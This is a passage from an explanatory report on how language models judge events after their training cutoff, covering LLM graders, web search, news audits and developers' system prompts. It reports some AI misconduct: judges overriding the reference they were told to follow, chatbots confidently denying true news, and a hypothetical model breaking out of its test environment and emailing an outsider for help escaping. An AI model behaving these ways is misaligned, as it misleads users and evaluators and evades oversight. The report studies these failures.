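| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% / 80% | 83% / 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 72% / 72% |

GPT-5.1 and o4-mini rejected many false passages about older events, evidently because they remembered the right answers. For events after the cutoff, they accepted false passages about as readily as true ones. The other models rarely rejected false passages, even about older events. Where acceptance rates were higher for false passages, the planted answers may have been easier to copy, so the rates don't necessarily show that models prefer falsehoods.

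No person could have done much better from the passages alone, because they came without a publisher or a second report to compare, and their style gave no clue about whether they were true. The questions also covered details of an event, such as a name, and assumed that the event had happened. A model that readily accepts a false name might still reject a report that a president had been captured.

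A second prompt, which asked the models to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or decline, made their performance worse on events after the cutoff. All six models gave fewer correct answers from true passages, and none had as large a drop in planted answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's planted answers fell from 72% to 61%, but its correct answers fell from 72% to 56%. It became more reluctant to answer but no better at telling true passages from false ones.

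For older events, the same prompt raised o4-mini's rate of planted answers from 34% to 87%. In one case, the model could correctly name Joe Biden's 2020 nominee for health secretary, but gave the planted name, Julian Castro, after the instruction to check. It apparently followed the instruction to answer from the passage instead of using its correct knowledge. A different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and told models to put their own knowledge first, restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers lost in this way.

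The rule "put your own knowledge first" works for older events because the models' training data covered them. For an event after the cutoff, a model following this rule would rely on training data that can't contain the answer, and could again reject a true report. A good rule would have to depend on when the event happened, so the model would also need its own cutoff and today's date to apply it.

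When no outside evidence is available, a model can at least state the basis for its verdict. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a model that judged 800 invented claims about eight events from after its cutoff and named a basis for each verdict. It reported no reliable basis for 55–63% of the claims about the Paris Olympics and three other subjects. The share was only 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum. Conspiracy theories about the forum are much older than the model's cutoff, so the model could reject many of the claims on general grounds, for example that the forum doesn't implant microchips in people.

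These are the model's own reports, and the researchers did not check them against its training data. Rejecting a claim because it resembles a conspiracy theory is also risky, since true events can resemble one. A story about soldiers seizing a foreign president at night and flying him to New York sounds invented, and a model that judged it by resemblance alone would probably reject it.

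## Models as graders of answers about changed facts

Many of the scores in the earlier sections came from LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. A judge usually receives a reference answer and an instruction to treat it as correct, so it shouldn't matter whether the fact was in the judge's training data. But the reference can conflict with the judge's stored knowledge, just as a news article can conflict with that of a model answering questions.

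### How a judge uses a reference answer

A judge model's prompt contains the question, a reference answer, the answer to be graded and some instructions. The judge replies "correct" or "incorrect", and researchers report the share of answers it marked correct. Simpler programs that look for the reference's exact words mark "ten campuses" wrong when the reference says "10". Judges avoid this mistake but have other weaknesses, much as automatic scores for translations missed errors involving new words.

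A researcher can write a reference today for a judge whose training ended last year, so the reference is often newer than the judge's knowledge. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026), for example, tested whether AI systems with web search notice recent deaths and departures from office that a user doesn't mention. One request asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write the foreword to a book. Tony Hoare, one such scientist, died on March 5, 2026. The judge, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, receives the news of his death and has to fail any response that suggests inviting him. A judge that relied on older knowledge would have no basis for failing that response.

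The benchmark partly protects against this. Phukan and colleagues kept a request only if the judge rejected all three answers that a system gave with search turned off. If the judge had ignored the news of a death, it would have accepted those answers and the request would have been excluded. The filter could still miss a judge that ignores the news only occasionally.

### What happens when the reference contradicts the judge

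Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. They took 1,000 questions from each of NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which labels its questions by how quickly their answers change.

The researchers made the replacements in two main ways. For a random swap, they took another answer of the same type from the same question set, so a question about a goalkeeper might get the name of someone who never played football. For a plausible swap, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that could have been right, such as the name of another goalkeeper. They kept a plausible swap only if none of the 13 judges accepted it as the true answer.

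GPT-4o then wrote one candidate sentence to match each reference. Each question therefore produced four cases, as in this example about how many campuses the University of California has:

| Reference given to the judge | Candidate | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (original) | There are 10 | correct |
| 10 (original) | There are 126 | incorrect |
| 126 (swapped) | There are 126 | correct |
| 126 (swapped) | There are 10 | incorrect |

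The right verdict depends only on whether the candidate matches the reference. For N questions, a judge's accuracy with the original references is its number of right verdicts in the first two rows divided by 2N. Its accuracy with swapped references is the same fraction for the last two rows. Lee and colleagues subtract the second accuracy from the first and call the result the reference-polarity accuracy gap. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero.

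The gaps were largest on the science questions with random swaps. The table shows accuracy for seven of the judges, then splits the swapped-reference results by candidate. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference | Passed the candidate that matched the swap | Failed the candidate that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
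| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

(The last two columns should average to the swapped-reference accuracy. The published figures for the larger reasoning model are slightly inconsistent.)

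The last two columns show that GPT-4o's errors were systematic, although its 49.8% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. It failed most candidates of both kinds. It seems to have passed only answers that matched both the reference and what it had learned in training, and no answer can match both when the reference is false. The small reasoning model made the opposite mistake and usually passed answers that matched either one. Llama-3.3-70B came closest to ignoring the reference and grading from memory.

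These mistakes would distort a test of recent knowledge in different ways, which a single accuracy figure would not show. If the judges treated a true new reference like a false one, GPT-4o would fail a system that knew the latest news, while the small reasoning model would also pass a system that gave last year's answer.

### Whether more capable judges do better

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't remove the problem. This holds for model size among models that answer without extended reasoning. On NQ-Open with random swaps, accuracy fell by 23.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, 30.4 points for the 32-billion model and 24.2 points for the 72-billion model.

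However, the paper's own figures don't support its broader claim that this is a fundamental limitation of current judges. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any question set. Reasoning models also improved with size. On science questions, accuracy fell by 40 points for the small Qwen-3 reasoning model and about 14 for the larger one. It fell by 49 points for the version of Qwen-3-30B without extended reasoning, so reasoning training probably matters more than size.

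Asking an ordinary model to reason does not replace that training. When the prompt told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its gap on science questions with random swaps grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which a correct verdict became wrong after the model reasoned, and in all of them the model explicitly overrode the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference was Bing Russell. GPT-4o noted that the candidate answer repeated the reference, but said that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, and it marked the candidate answer incorrect.

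The same instruction helped when the swaps were plausible, reducing GPT-4o's gap on FreshQA from 8.4 to 2.1 points. Perhaps reasoning makes the model more likely to detect an absurd reference, and so causes grading errors only when the reference is absurd. An explicit order to judge solely by the reference reduced the gap on science questions with random swaps to 34.1 points, which is still large.

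The judges researchers use may not do as well as GPT-5 did. Grading thousands of answers with a leading model is expensive, and Phukan and colleagues, for example, ran a small model at low reasoning effort.

### Why facts that change may be easier to grade

Lee and colleagues used another kind of swap to check that memory was causing the errors. They took questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. The gap almost disappeared. Judges can evidently follow a replaced reference when it agrees with their stored knowledge, so the task format hadn't caused the errors.

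The gaps were also larger when the replacement was a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it was an obscure one. A judge model's training data contains a lot about Johnson, so the model can confidently rule him out for the part, but it has little basis for ruling out a name that rarely appears in that data.

FreshQA labels its questions by whether their answers never change, change slowly or change fast. The gap was smallest for the fast-changing ones, and Lee and colleagues suggest that judges have weaker stored knowledge of these and so rely more on the reference. This is encouraging because judges seem to accept corrections most readily on the facts most likely to have changed since their training. The result is less reassuring for surprising changes to facts that had been stable for decades.

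All the swapped references are false, so these experiments only imitate real change. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a judge should follow the reference whether or not it is true. The experiments are a fair test of that, but a judge that rejects "126 campuses" may be responding to signs of error that a true update wouldn't have. Random swaps on science questions are the least like real updates, which are unlikely to replace an answer with a random term. Plausible swaps on FreshQA are the most like real updates, and on those GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 89.6%, and GPT-5's from 100% to 99.7%.

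The unswapped part of the test contains better evidence about true references, though Lee and colleagues don't use it this way. GPT-4o's own answers disagreed with the original reference on 200 of the FreshQA questions. When it judged candidates that matched the original references, it passed about 97% of them across the whole set and rejected only about 15. Even if all of these rejections were among the 200, it accepted at least 185 true references that differed from its own answer. It was probably guessing on some of the 200, so they aren't all strong conflicts, but the result suggests that even GPT-4o usually accepts a correction when it is true.

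*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes 115 questions whose answers depend on real amendments to German law from after November 1, 2024. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid, but before January 1 of that year it would have needed a handwritten signature. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers, and a legal expert independently scored a sample of 192 answers covering all three kinds of question in the study. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model and the expert reached 0.82 on the recent amendments, compared with 0.70 on questions that required an older version of a law.

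The judge also graded reasoning separately from outcomes. Without access to the law, GPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome on 40% of the recent amendments. A correct outcome is easy to reach when the choice is often between "lawful" and "unlawful", and the judge gave none of those answers full marks for reasoning.

This isn't a clean test of a judge that lacks the new fact. Prior and colleagues chose the November date to suit the models that answered, and Kim and colleagues report a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Flash, so it may have read about some of the amendments. The reference answers also explained the law at length, which probably makes an unfamiliar reference easier to accept. Lee and colleagues gave their judges only a name, a number or a short phrase.

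### A warning about frontier models

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) warn in *Task Matters* that the most advanced models may be more biased as judges than earlier ones. Their study measured something different from the one that produced GPT-5's result, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

Sun and colleagues first identified the answer each model consistently gave about a topic, then gave it passages that agreed with or contradicted that answer. One topic was the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. For a model that answers that a boulder made them, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity did, and an implausible one is that a dance party did. The researchers also varied the task, so that the model had to answer either from the passage alone or from its own knowledge while ignoring the passage.

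When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with passages that implausibly contradicted what it knew than with passages that agreed, the largest drop of the six models. When it had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with agreeing passages to 33.7% with plausible contradictions.

Sun and colleagues support their warning about judges with the second result and with the finding that GPT-5.2 had consistent beliefs on more of the questions than the other models. But in the second result, GPT-5.2 followed the supplied text when it should have used its memory, which is the opposite of the mistake a judge makes when it ignores its reference. The 31-point drop supports the warning better because in that case the model relied on its memory despite an instruction not to.

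Even that result comes from multiple-choice questions about a passage, where a model must find the relevant claim and work out which option it supports. A judge with a short reference often needs only to check whether two phrases name the same thing. That is closer to a third task in the study, copying a sentence from the passage, where contradictions made little difference to any model.

Sun and colleagues tested one judge, GPT-4o, on 50 examples. Its agreement with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. The example they print includes a passage with advice to treat toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether toothache can be treated at home, the reference answer was "Yes", and the candidate answer repeated the passage. GPT-4o marked this answer wrong because the advice was dangerous and incorrect. Stored knowledge clearly affected this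 verdict, but a tendency to reject harmful advice may also have affected it, and few updates to a fact would trigger that tendency.

Lee and colleagues' result for GPT-5 is therefore the better evidence about frontier judges, because GPT-5 did the grading. GPT-5.2 and later models could still have a problem, since neither study tested them as judges.

### When the supplied record is incomplete

A judge can also rely too much on the information it is given. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes these as numbered documents called RFCs and records exactly which ones have replaced which. RFC 2821, for example, specified how servers pass email to one another until RFC 5321 replaced it in 2008.

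The researchers used 48 such replacements. Each question was about which document specified a particular technology on a given date, and the judge had to review an answer that cited one RFC. The researchers gave the judge the titles, dates and summaries of the older and newer documents, but removed the sentences that mentioned the replacement. In most conditions they also included a line from a record of replacements, with the cited document's status.

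Shah and colleagues included correct answers that cited old documents, to detect judges that object to anything old. Some of these answers were dated before the cited RFC was replaced. Others, which they call decoys, cited an RFC that a newer one had amended but not replaced, so it was still in force. These controls proved useful in a pilot, where Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, objected to 42 of 48 outdated citations but also to 43 of 48 citations that were correct on their date.

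With a complete record, the four judges in the main study each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A program that just looked up the RFC in the record would catch all 48. The researchers then removed 24 of the replacements from the record at random, so that it listed each of those outdated documents as "in force".

The judge now had to notice evidence in the documents of a replacement that was missing from the record. Each cell in the table gives the number of these 24 outdated citations the judge caught, then the number of false alarms on the 48 decoys.

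| What the judge saw besides the two documents | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 9 | 13 / 6 |
| The record: "in force" | 1 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| The record: "no replacement recorded" | 6 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 11 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| The record, labelled an unverified note | 18 / 4 | 24 / 10 | 17 / 9 | 2 / 1 |
| The record, with a warning that it was incomplete | 22 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 7 | 5 / 1 |

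Every judge caught fewer outdated citations with the incomplete record than with no record. The email standard was one of the 24, and Gemini and Claude both caught that error from the documents alone but missed it when the record listed RFC 2821 as in force. Training data has included text about the replacement of RFC 2821 for years, so the judges probably ignored what they had learned in training as well as the evidence in the documents.

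The same pattern appeared when Shah and colleagues removed a different random set of 24, half of which were also in the first set. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4 and Claude's from 19 to 12.

Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Gemma passed the answer without objection in all of their misses, and Claude did so in 13 of its 15. This may partly be because the reply form had no option for reporting a conflict between the record and the documents. When the researchers added one, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, but none of the others chose it more than three times. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts but still passed the answers when it had no obvious way to report them.

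It was reasonable for the judges to follow the record, since the prompt presented it as an official lookup and gave no hint of gaps, and doing so prevented most of the false alarms on decoys. But if the record is often incomplete, the lack of a listed replacement is weak evidence that none exists, and the judges treated it as strong evidence. Even when the record said "no replacement recorded", which was true, they still lost most of the catches they had lost when it said "in force".

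### What a warning restores and what it costs

After a warning that the record might omit replacements, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught nearly as many citations as they had without the record, and Claude returned to its original 17. Claude's improvement was too small to be statistically significant with only 24 items. Gemma recovered only 5 of the 13 citations it had caught from the documents alone. The warning also brought back false alarms on decoys. Gemini and GPT-5.5 raised as many as they had without the record, and Claude raised nearly as many.

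Shah and colleagues infer that these judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, instead of weighing the two. They argue that a judge that weighed both would have no reason to object to more decoys after the warning. This seems too strict. The record's line reads "in force" both for a decoy and for an outdated document whose replacement is missing. A judge that learns the record has gaps should trust that line less in both cases, so it will inevitably raise some extra false alarms unless the documents show which case applies.

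Every decoy that a judge wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document. Judges missed replacements more often when the title differed from the original's, and Gemma caught only 2 of 15 of these. The judges seem to have used resemblance between documents as a sign that one replaced the other. That works fairly well for internet standards, but it could fail for contracts, because an amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes.

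Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how incomplete the record is. With the warning, GPT-5.5 caught 23 of 24 unrecorded replacements, up from 9 without it, an increase of 58 percentage points. It also raised false alarms on 8 of 48 decoys (17%), up from none. Suppose a judge with those rates reviews 1,000 answers, each citing a document that is listed as in force but has a newer document on the same subject.

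| Share of the cited documents that are really outdated | Extra errors caught | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29 | 158 |
| 22% | 128 | 130 |
| 50% | 292 | 83 |

If a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, the warning helps only when more than about 22% of the documents are outdated. If a missed error is ten times as bad, as it might be in legal advice, the warning helps even when only 5% are outdated. The rates come from a few dozen items, so the threshold is approximate.

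### When judges follow memory and when they follow the source

Lee and colleagues found judges that overrode their source, while Shah and colleagues found judges that relied on it too much. Model generation partly explains the difference. GPT-4o and the other judges that most often rejected a false reference are older models or don't reason at length. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference, and GPT-5.5 followed the incomplete record more often than not. This fits a trend towards judges that do what the prompt implies, though no study has given the same judges both tests.

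The materials also differ. Judges resisted false references most when they firmly knew the answer and the reference was absurd, such as a random answer to a science question. A line stating that a technical standard is still in force is plausible, and few models are likely to firmly know the status of each RFC. Accepting a false reference also meant approving a statement that the judge would otherwise reject, whereas accepting the record only meant passing an answer that looked fine.

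Most real updates are more like the record than the absurd references. A new chief executive or deadline is plausible and concerns something everyone expects to change, so a recent judge model given the correct new answer will probably grade by it. The bigger risk is that the reference is out of date. FreshQA's maintainers re-check its answers every week, but many question sets get no such maintenance. If a system finds the current answer through search but a year-old reference gives the old one, a judge that follows the reference will mark the correct answer wrong. A judge with newer knowledge than the reference could catch the problem only if it followed the reference less strictly.

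A reference answer can supply a fact that the judge model lacks, but it rarely explains an unfamiliar concept. Suppose the question is why TerraUSD lost its value and the reference reads "Its sister coin Luna collapsed". One answer says that holders sold both coins at once, so swapping one for the other no longer supported the price. This describes the same failure as the reference, though it doesn't name Luna. Another answer says that the issuer ran out of Luna to sell, which is a different failure. A judge that doesn't understand how the coins worked might well accept the second answer because it mentions Luna and reject the first.

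Similarly, the model that graded Korean definitions for Kim and colleagues agreed with a human rater less often when more of the definitions were close but not exact. A judge can't decide whether a close answer is acceptable without knowing which differences matter.

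## How to check a model's verdict on a recent development

Someone who doubts a model's verdict can often get a better one by adding the information the model lacks to the prompt. If an event such as the capture of a president is missing from its training data, a news article can help but a definition doesn't. A news article may not help when the model lacks a concept, such as how a stablecoin works, and an explanation of the concept may be more useful.

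### Which remedy suits which gap

| Remedy | Gap it can close | Evidence that it works | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| State today's date | None directly, but it can stop a model from treating its lack of memory as evidence | Weak, since models can name the right year and still behave as if it were earlier | All missing words, facts and concepts |
| Turn on web search | Missing facts and many missing words | Strong for facts, good for words | Concepts that web pages take for granted |
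| Give a definition | Missing words and simple missing concepts | Good for invented words with ordinary meanings | Borderline cases that depend on the concept's purpose |
| Add worked cases | Missing concepts | Indirect, from example sentences that teach new words | Cases unlike the examples |
| Use a newer model | All three, once people have written enough about the development | Good for words | Anything from shortly before its cutoff or later |
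| Ask a human expert | All three | Mostly indirect | Developments that nobody understands well yet |

Telling a model the date often adds nothing, because the developer already provides it. Anthropic's prompt for its chat apps includes the current date and time, and a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, is about OpenAI adding a date to other companies' prompts. Stating the date is most useful for people who use a model through other software. For example, Anthropic's updates to its chat prompts don't apply to its service for outside developers.

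A worked case is an example with the right verdict and the reason for it. For the invented law about guests, a worked case could describe the friend who buys the household's food and explain that he counts as a guest because the city wants to know who lives where. That explanation supplies the law's purpose, which the definition left out. Example sentences help models learn new words, but they don't sort cases or give reasons, so they are only indirect evidence that worked cases help.

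The best evidence for switching to a newer model comes from Kim and colleagues, who reported how many Korean words from each year a model could define. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024 and GPT-5.6 Sol's in February 2026. The table gives the percentage of words collected from the web that each model defined exactly from the word alone. Each row covers 72 to 183 words.

| Year the word first appeared | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
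|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 65 | 69 |
| 2023 | 35 | 56 |
| 2024 | 28 | 57 |
| 2025 | 23 | 42 |
| 2026 | 24 | 26 |

Sol was far ahead on words from 2023 to 2025 but hardly ahead on words from 2026. If Sol were just better at guessing, it should have kept its lead on the newest words, so its later training data probably explains most of that earlier lead. But Sol still missed most of the words from 2025.

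An expert can close any of the gaps, but experts are slow and expensive, and a development can be too new even for them. When the pandemic changed what vaccine tweets were about, the people who labelled them for Müller and Salathé agreed with one another less often.

### Why chatbots that can search often don't

Web search helps only if the chatbot uses it. According to CJR, live searches take time and computing power, so companies don't run one for every question. In a step called routing, an automated system decides whether to search based on the question and its context. Companies don't disclose how their routing works, and it probably changes often. The system can wrongly treat a question as one the model can answer from its training.

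*Wired* advised users to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past. CJR objects that this makes users responsible for a decision they can't see or control, and argues that a company that advertises up-to-date answers has sold a defective product if its chatbot doesn't search when asked a plain question about current events. That seems fair, but users still have to work around the defect until companies fix it.

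According to OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, search is available by default with every model. ChatGPT may not use it for a given answer, so the page recommends looking for cited web sources. If there are none, the user can ask for a search or paste in an article. Pasting worked well for the larger models in Walters and colleagues' test, and it is safer because a search might find the wrong page.

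Routing questions to search may work worst on old words with new senses. A question about a "demonetized" cooking channel contains no unfamiliar word, so a system that searches when something looks new might not search. This is a guess, since nobody outside the companies knows which signals trigger a search.

### Why search supplies facts more readily than concepts

Kim and colleagues asked three models to define Korean words that appeared after the models' training cutoffs. With web search, all three defined far more words exactly than they did from the word alone, but the share of partly right definitions also rose. Search removed most of GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious mistakes, and most of its remaining mistakes were subtle.

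Forty-six of the words were new to all three models. For nine of them, no model could give an exact definition even with search. At least one model had defined two of those nine exactly after reading a single example sentence, so a well-chosen example can succeed where a search fails. Sonnet 5 ran an average of 5.8 searches for every five words, Sol 3.2 and Flash-Lite 1.8. Unless some searches covered several words at once, Flash-Lite didn't look up most of them, which may partly explain why it benefited least from search.

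One reason a concept is harder to get from a search than a word's meaning is that the model has to search for the right thing. The words in a question about Maduro's capture are enough to find reports of it. But a model that mistakes a stablecoin for a pegged currency may search for the central bank's reserves and find pages about central banks instead of stablecoins.

The pages a model finds may assume that readers already know the concept. A report that USDC has fallen to 90 cents can name the failed bank without explaining who is allowed to exchange coins for dollars. Explanations usually appear later than news, so this problem should be worst in the first weeks after a development.

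A model can copy a fact from a page, but it may have to apply a concept to a case the page doesn't discuss. On CL-bench, models often misapplied material even when the prompt contained everything they needed. A model may still do well if it finds a good explanation of a popular concept.

### Audits of AI answers about news

The largest recent test of chatbots on current events is EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* lists the main results:

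- 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.
- 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions.
- 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information.
- Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

The 45% figure overstates how often the chatbots got the news wrong, because it includes accurate answers with bad attributions. The 20% figure is closer, but it combines outdated and invented answers, so it can't show how often a chatbot failed to find or accept recent news.

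Both kinds of failure occurred. Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report on the study, says Copilot gave the wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary elections because it overlooked the vote of May 2025. It also says Gemini denied that Boeing's astronauts had been stranded on the International Space Station and called the story a misinterpretation of reality. According to the same report, the assistants no longer refused questions, which some had done in an earlier BBC study. The EBU and BBC found some improvement since that study, but so many answers were inaccurate that the drop in refusals is only partly a benefit.

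Later tests were smaller. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication, presented in January, with similar results. In August, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots challenged the false claims more often than the search engines did. For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv in June, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot identified the claim as false.

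This is encouraging, because the shelling was too recent for most models' training data. But the questions came from false stories, so a chatbot could do very well on them by rejecting every startling claim. The same chatbot would fail *Wired*'s question about Maduro, because the surprising claim in it was true.

Search can also lead a chatbot to bad sources. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Euronews, 2026) reports one such case. Even when the sources are good, a chatbot may rely on too few of them. The IPPR, a British think tank, examined more than 2,500 links that four AI tools gave in response to 100 news questions. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that, on average, 34% of each tool's citations of news outlets went to a single outlet. Gemini and ChatGPT both cited *The Guardian* most, so when two chatbots agree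 about a news story, they may be relying on the same newspaper.

Readers can find this out by opening the links, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they do, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

### What developers tell their models about the cutoff

Anthropic publishes some of the instructions that its chat apps place before each conversation. In April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison called it the only major AI lab to do so (Willison (2026) keeps a record of how the instructions change). The current instructions for Claude Opus 5 appear in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page with the prompt in English. They give the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff and ask it to do the following:

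- Answer "the way a highly informed individual in May 2026 would" when talking to someone from today.
- When asked about current news or officeholders, give its latest information, note that it may be outdated, and suggest a web search.
- Neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't check without searching.

The July 24 version, in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), has the same wording. A model that followed the last instruction would not have answered "That didn't happen" to the question about Maduro.

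Anthropic also supplies one missing fact directly in the prompt. In June 2026, the company suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls. It restored access on July 1 after the government lifted the controls. The prompt describes these events, explains that they happened after the model's cutoff, and instructs the model to confirm them and not deny the suspension. Anthropic evidently thought Claude might deny it without this instruction.

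These instructions help when a model lacks facts but do little when it lacks a concept. A model that mistakes a stablecoin for a pegged currency isn't recalling anything false or outdated about currencies, so nothing prompts it to add a warning. The first instruction might even encourage the mistake, because the highly informed individual of 1990 would ask about the central bank.

What Claude does may also differ from what Anthropic asks for. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published version is for some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on, where the instructions on weighing search results would matter most.

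OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how the company's models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from factual errors. The October 27 version also says that OpenAI's released models don't yet fully follow the document. Under the Spec, models should by default ignore any instructions they find in search results. This protects them against web pages designed to take control of them, but the rule covers only instructions, so a model can follow it and still accept what a page reports as true.

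### Four checks on an invented agreement

A user who can't ask an expert can run four quick checks. Researchers have used similar comparisons in experiments, but no study seems to have measured how many bad verdicts users would catch with these checks, so they are only proposals.

Suppose several AI companies signed an agreement last month with this clause: "If any signatory's model breaks out of its test environment, all signatories stop training their largest models until an outside inspector approves a restart." They call this a "linked pause". A user asks a model whether the agreement will make accidents less likely.

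The nearest familiar concept to a linked pause is a voluntary pledge, so the model may answer that everything depends on the penalties for breaking it. Penalties matter, but so does whether rivals also stop. Under an ordinary pledge, a company that admits to an accident stops work while its rivals carry on, whereas under a linked pause the rivals stop too, so the company loses less of its lead. This also gives the rivals a reason to argue that no breakout occurred, so a good verdict should cover who decides whether there was one.

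### Restating the case without the new term

The user asks about "the linked-pause agreement" in one conversation and describes the clause without the term in another. If the first answer is about a pledge and the second is about the rivals' incentives, the model probably lacked only the word, and the user should rely on the second answer.

If the two verdicts match, the model may understand the agreement, or it may have treated the agreement as a pledge both times. Matching verdicts are therefore weak evidence that the model has the concept.

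Disagreement can also be misleading, because models often change their answers for no good reason. The EBU and BBC's guide to the failures of news assistants lists undue sensitivity to the wording of a question. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, however the user words the question. Two answers will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though the new term makes no difference. If the user asks each version five times and compares the majority answers, they will disagree only about 11% of the time. Asking several times is tedious, but a single pair of answers is weak evidence.

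Di Bonaventura and colleagues made a similar comparison in their study of hate speech, but they didn't measure how often a changed verdict exposed a mistake.

### Sorting a clear case and a borderline case

Next, the user pastes in the clause and asks the model to apply it to a clear case where the old and new concepts give different answers. For example, one company's model breaks out of its test environment, and the user asks whether a second company, whose models have behaved perfectly, has to stop training. A linked pause requires it to stop but an ordinary pledge doesn't, so an answer of "no" means the model has reverted to the familiar concept.

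In the borderline case, a model emails someone outside the test environment to ask for help getting out, and nobody replies. The clause doesn't establish whether this counts as breaking out, so, as with the guest who buys groceries, a good answer would depend on the rule's purpose. The email should probably count if the rule is meant to catch dangerous behaviour early, but perhaps not if it is meant to contain damage that has already begun.

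A wrong answer to the clear case is strong evidence that the model can't use the concept, but a right answer is much weaker evidence that it can, since a model that guessed would be right half the time. Four clear cases would be a better test, because a model that guessed would get all four right only about 6% of the time, as long as the right answer isn't always "yes".

This check works only if the user can tell from the text what the right answer is. It also doesn't show whether the model can work out the agreement's consequences. A model could sort every case correctly and still fail to identify that the agreement changes a company's reasons for reporting an accident.

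### Asking about a recent event with a known answer

The user can check whether the model can get recent facts by asking about an event from around the same time whose outcome is known. Asking one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no works best, because a model that answers yes to everything or no to everything will get one wrong. For example, the user might ask whether Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is true, and whether it withdrew the model permanently that month, which is false.

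However, these would be poor questions for Claude Opus 5, because its prompt describes the suspension. It could answer both correctly without searching or having learned anything about June 2026 in training. A question about the result of a local election or a minor sports match would be better, since developers are unlikely to put that in a prompt.

If the model denies the true event, the user should also distrust what it says about the agreement. If it answers both questions correctly and cites recent pages, it can find and accept news from that period. It may still answer the question about the agreement without searching, since routing can treat two questions differently, so the user should look for sources in that answer too. The check doesn't test for missing concepts. Pęzik and colleagues and Li and colleagues used the same idea, with hundreds or thousands of questions, to measure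 how far models' knowledge extends.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs

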